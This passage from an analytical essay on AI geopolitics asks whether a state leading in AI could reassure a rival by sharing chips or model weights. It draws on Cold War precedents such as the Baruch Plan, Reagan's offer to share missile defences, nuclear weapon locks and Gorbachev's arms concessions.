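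Defensive measures may be the best kind of hedge, since they need not hurt the leader. Suppose the rival could get most of the effect of full opposition by securing its military networks and hiding its missile launchers better, and these steps alone had a 0.35 chance of defeating a bid for dominance. A hegemony-seeking leader would then get 13.5 by sharing the chips, and would refuse, while a benign leader would still lose only 6. But defences this effective may not exist, and if they did, the rival would need less reassurance.

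*Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) proposes the opposite approach, in which a declining state withdraws from a region and watches what the rising state does there. A hostile state is more likely to act on its aims when it faces fewer constraints, so good behaviour is stronger evidence that the rising state is benign. Yoder finds that withdrawal is most informative when it comes early, while the declining state is still strong. The approach seems less useful against an AI leader, which could ignore the region and wait for its decisive advantage.

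Hedging for information also requires some understanding between the two governments. Yoder, in *The Uncertainty of Decline*, examined four historical cases, including Britain's responses to the rise of Germany and the United States, and found that leaders were largely unaware that limited opposition could reveal anything about a rising state's intentions. A president who had just given away valuable technology and then saw the recipient continue its cyberattacks would probably not think of the attacks as a way to make the gift more credible, and might well decide that the rival had been hostile all along.

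## Earlier offers to share strategic technology

Four Cold War cases come closest to the transfers described so far, but in none of them did a leading power hand its rival anything that mattered for dominance. Twice the United States made a large offer that never took effect. It also shared one small safety device, which cost it no advantage. In the last case the Soviet Union gave up some of its own power to attack, but gave the West no technology. (The bargain behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which states got civilian help for renouncing the bomb, was a trade and not a signal.)

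The transfer condition depends on how much dominance the leader gives up, so the table shows what the giver would have lost in each case, and when.

| Case | What the giver offered | When it would take effect | Could the giver reverse it? | Dominance given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American bombs and know-how, to an international authority | Once controls were working | Yes, until the last stages | An atomic monopoly, eventually |
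| Missile defence, 1985–86 | A share in defences that nobody had yet built | At least seven years later | Yes, until delivery | Perhaps a safe first strike, eventually |
| Nuclear weapon locks, early 1960s | Basic designs | At once | No | None |
| Soviet concessions, 1987–88 | Destroying missiles, disbanding tank divisions | Within about three years | Only slowly | Much of its capacity to attack Western Europe |

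### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, told a new United Nations commission that the country was ready to give them up. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and only that authority could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch took most of this from an earlier American report that followed the ideas of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. His one major change, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was to demand that violators face punishments no great power could veto.

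According to the speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only after a system of control was operating and punishments were in place. Before then, it would disclose what other governments needed to understand the proposal, but further information would have to wait until they had ratified a treaty. The authority would receive the know-how, so the Soviet Union would get only a share in it.

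Other countries would have had to make concessions before the United States did. One of the authority's earliest tasks was to survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have opened its mines to foreigners, and perhaps shut down its own bomb programme, while the Americans still had their weapons. During that period, the United States would have had a better chance of dominance than without the plan, and it could have withdrawn at any stage and kept its bombs.

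Even the completed plan might not have made the two countries equal. Baruch estimated that a country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps twelve months or less if it seized one of the authority's plants. The Americans had already built bombs, so they would presumably have been the quickest. Still, they were offering a lot by giving up their monopoly.

The value of the American atomic monopoly depended on how long it would last, and American officials disagreed about that. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need another ten to twenty years to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the wartime science, expected the lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first Soviet test came in August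 1949, so Bush and Conant were much closer. An official who wanted hegemony would have hated the plan if he agreed with Groves, but if he agreed with Bush and Conant, he might have been glad to get something for an advantage that was about to expire.

A leader also risks less by offering technology than by transferring it, because the rival may turn the offer down. In the worked case, a hegemony-seeking leader gets 15 by refusing to share and 5 by sharing. Suppose it makes an offer instead, and a rejection wins it enough sympathy abroad that its loss from opposition falls from 15 to 12, raising its payoff to 18. It then gains by making the offer if it thinks the chance of acceptance is below about 23%. A benign leader also gains by making the offer, so the rival learns nothing from it about which type of leader it faces.

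American officials had reason to think the chance was low. Baruch would not compromise, and the Carnegie Endowment quotes his belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it." Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, so its proposal, like Baruch's, asked the other side to go first.

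In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the United Nations that Baruch's plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files that show how much thought he and Molotov gave to appearances. When the Americans complained that Soviet proposals left out international control, Molotov suggested adding inspections, and Stalin agreed within two days. At the end of the year, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect.

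The American sacrifice came last in the plan, but reordering the stages would not have helped if Stalin was determined to build a bomb anyway. He had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would certainly not have given up building a bomb.

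Gromyko added, however, that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin's refusal may therefore have rested partly on what he believed about the Americans, so the form of the offer may have mattered. A plan that began with destroying American bombs would have tested this. But even a benign American government might have rejected such a plan, because the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and feared the Soviet troops in Europe.

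### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

Forty years later, President Ronald Reagan cited the 1946 offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, as proof of American good intentions. He said the United States could have dictated to the whole world when it alone had the bomb, but had not done so. That restraint was probably better evidence than the offer, because it lasted for four years, while the United States never had to give anything up under the offer. Even so, a handful of bombs might not have been enough to dictate to the Soviet Union, given the strength of its army.

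In 1983 Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find ways of shooting down ballistic missiles. Soviet officials said the United States might strike first and then use its defences to stop any surviving Soviet missiles. Reagan thought this fear was genuine. At the Geneva summit in November 1985, and again the next year, he offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union.

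Under his June 1986 guidance to officials, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, each side would first invite the other to watch its tests. Once the tests had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it. Neither side would deploy defences until both had agreed to cut their ballistic missiles.

Reagan's letter to Gorbachev of July 25, 1986 put deployment of missile defences at least seven and a half years away, as Time reported. That meant early 1994 at the earliest, five years after Reagan had to leave office. By the end of the Reykjavik summit that October, the United States was proposing that both sides eliminate their ballistic missiles over ten years, after which either could deploy defences, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*.

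The United States would have benefited in the meantime. Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan in June that the key aim was "how to lock in SDI" for later administrations, and Reagan agreed that a treaty on sharing would do that. According to the U.S. State Department, an official briefing a colleague on the July letter wrote that SDI was not a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union would therefore have accepted the American programme at once in return for a share of its results years later. Those terms would have suited a hegemony-seeking leader well, since it could have kept its full chance of dominance until it broke its promise.

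Inside the government, officials were narrowing what "sharing" meant. Reagan's science adviser, Jay Keyworth, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control defences based in space. Joint control might well have met the transfer condition, because the United States could hardly have used a shield against the Soviet Union if Soviet officers helped control it. An interagency study rejected the proposal. Poindexter, the national security adviser, told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that joint control could let the Soviets secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it.

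According to the same memo, any other scheme would have to show credibly that the United States did not seek superiority, fit American policy on technology transfer, and be of no use for developing countermeasures. These aims conflict. A rival that can't learn anything useful about a shield has little protection from it, so a leader that shares on those terms gives up little of its advantage. But a benign government could reasonably worry about countermeasures too, because it would want its defences to work.

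On the afternoon of October 11, Gorbachev said that he could not take the offer seriously, according to the American notes in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and it would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

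The remark about milk factories was a good argument. If a government refuses to sell a rival goods that barely affect dominance, the rival has little reason to expect it to give away a technology that affects dominance much more. The refusal suggests that whatever prevents those sales will also prevent the transfer of the technology, though it does not show that the government seeks hegemony.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that Reagan tried again the next morning, proposing a binding treaty. He said that the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to laboratories for ten years, starting immediately, and the summit ended without an agreement.

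Disbelief may not fully explain this. Gorbachev also said that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily, because the Soviets could respond to it more cheaply. If that was true, a share in the system would have been worth little to him even if he had trusted Reagan. But he may have been playing down his concern, since his interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, later called space defence the most sensitive issue for the Soviet side.

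### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers more loosely to sharing the technology. Neither account describes handing over finished locks, so it seems safest to say that the United States shared the idea and a rough design.

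The Soviet Union could use this information at once, and the United States could never take it back. But the transfer did not change the American chance of dominance, so the Soviet Union could learn nothing from it about American ambitions. It could infer only that the Americans wanted to avoid an accidental war. A leader of either type is safer if no rogue officer can launch its rival's missiles. If that safety is worth 2 to the leader, each type gains 2 by sharing the design, whether or not the rival opposes it.

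A hegemony-seeking leader might even have had an extra reason to share the locks. If every weapon needs a code from the capital, an attack that destroys the capital could leave the surviving weapons unusable. But sharing the locks could also lead the recipient to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND says that American policymakers decided against giving them to Pakistan because they feared this.

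The case is better evidence about how rivals come to cooperate. RAND argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make the sharing possible, and that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. The Soviet Union could evidently accept a useful idea without believing that the United States was benign.

AI safety research resembles the locks, but it is harder to separate from capability. Developers make models safer by training them on people's ratings of their answers, which also makes the models more useful. A test that measures how well a model can hack could also help developers train a model to hack better. RAND therefore suggests that the United States might do better to discuss subjects such as incident reporting with China, since even a few months' lead could matter.

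This spillover is a danger to the leader, but it is also the only part of such sharing that could reveal whether the leader is benign or seeks hegemony. It would probably be too small to do so. Each month of lead adds 0.05 to the leader's chance of dominance, so if sharing safety methods shortened the lead by two weeks, that chance would fall by about 0.025. The base case requires a reduction of at least 0.3.

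### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his theory of reassurance to Gorbachev, who gave up military power that an aggressive Soviet Union would have wanted to keep. Gorbachev began with proposals at Reykjavik. Shultz remembered him laying "concession after concession" on the table, and Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, thought the offer was the best Soviet proposal in 25 years.

Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, saw a weakness in Gorbachev's offer to remove all Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe, because the Soviets could move them to Asia and later move them back. The next morning Gorbachev agreed to keep only 100 warheads in Asia. He had also dropped his demand to count British and French missiles. Then he asked when the Americans would start making concessions.

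At that point Gorbachev still insisted that his proposals were a package. The missile cuts depended on limits to SDI, and when Reagan refused the limits, there was no deal on either. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles from the package. This made the offer more informative, because he was now willing to give up the missiles without getting the limits on SDI, which he had wanted most.

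The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. War on the Rocks credits the treaty to Reagan's ambition, Nitze's bureaucratic skill, and Gorbachev's hopes of reducing nuclear weapons. The treaty banned the missiles everywhere, including Asia, which answered Perle's objection. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each side watched the other.

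A year later Gorbachev went further and asked for nothing in return. In a speech to the United Nations in December 1988, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks within two years. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. A Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks near the border. The Soviet Union could have reversed the cuts, but the West would have had plenty of warning if new divisions began to appear.

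Some American leaders changed their minds about the Soviet Union sooner than others. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had complained about Reagan calling it an evil empire. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said those words belonged to another era. But in January 1989, a month after Gorbachev's speech on troop cuts, the incoming national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance.

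Soviet economic decline could explain the same concessions. At Reykjavik, Reagan complained that the Soviet Union had not bought the grain it had promised to, and Gorbachev replied that falling oil prices had taken the money. A government short of money might cut its army whatever its intentions. Suppose a hostile Soviet leader valued dominating Europe at 100 and thought the cuts would lower the chance of it from 10% to 2%, an expected loss of 8. If the cuts also saved money he valued at 10, he would have made them even if he did not care what the West thought.

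The choice of cuts is some evidence against this explanation. A government that only wanted to save money could have cut anywhere, but Gorbachev removed the forces that most alarmed the West. However, tank divisions stationed abroad are expensive, so someone looking for savings might also have started there. Both explanations can be true, since economic trouble may have helped persuade Soviet leaders that they had no use for an empire. The difference mattered less for Western security than it might seem, because even a hostile successor to Gorbachev would have had fewer tanks.

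### What four cases can show

None of these cases tests the central claim that a large, lasting transfer would separate benign leading powers from hegemony-seeking ones, because no leading power made such a transfer. The American offers fit the claim that a rival will discount a sacrifice that comes last. But Stalin might have rejected any plan in 1946, even one in which the United States destroyed its bombs first, and Gorbachev may not have wanted missile defences on any terms.

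Gorbachev's concessions come closest to success, but Kydd was already using the theory to explain them, so they can't independently test it. The Soviet Union was also falling behind, so it had less dominance to give up. A country leading in AI would have to make its sacrifice just as dominance seemed to be getting nearer, which is much harder to ask of any government.

There is also no agreement on which type each government was. Checking whether a rival read a signal correctly requires independent evidence of the sender's intentions, and historians still argue over what Truman and Stalin wanted. At Reykjavik even the American government's position was unclear, since Reagan seems to have meant his offer sincerely while his officials were writing conditions that would have made it meaningless.

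States sometimes give up advantages for the sake of stability. Patell and Guest note that at points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war. This gives some reason to hope that a government would accept a smaller AI lead, though the United States kept control of those forces and could redesign them.

### Free copies and private owners

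A leading power that gives away model weights keeps its own copy, so it loses only its lead over the rival. Giving away chips is more like the Soviet Union destroying its missiles, because it leaves the giver with fewer.

Copying removes the delay that made both American offers easy to doubt. Baruch's authority would have needed years to survey mines and take over plants, and in 1986 there was no working missile defence to share. A government with a finished AI model could deliver it within a day, before asking for anything in return. If it offered the weights only after years of verified controls, the rival could fairly ask why. The leader might have a good reason, such as a fear that terrorists would steal the model, but a hegemony-seeking leader could give the same reason.

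Baruch could offer American atomic bombs because the government owned them, though he still had to make the offer subject to approval at home. Companies own the leading AI models, so a president who wanted to give one to China would have to buy it or force its developer to hand it over. If the government took the weights without paying, shareholders would bear much of the cost, and China might wonder how much the president had sacrificed. Buying them would at least show China how much the government had paid.

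Patell and Guest expect that the US government could buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, or become more closely involved in running those companies. Until either happens, a rival will find it hard to tell a company's decision from a government's.

Gorbachev's objection would still apply, however, even if private companies own the technology. Private companies made much of the industrial equipment he complained about, and the US government stopped them from selling it. Chinese officials could likewise answer an American offer of model weights by listing the chips that Washington still would not let them buy.
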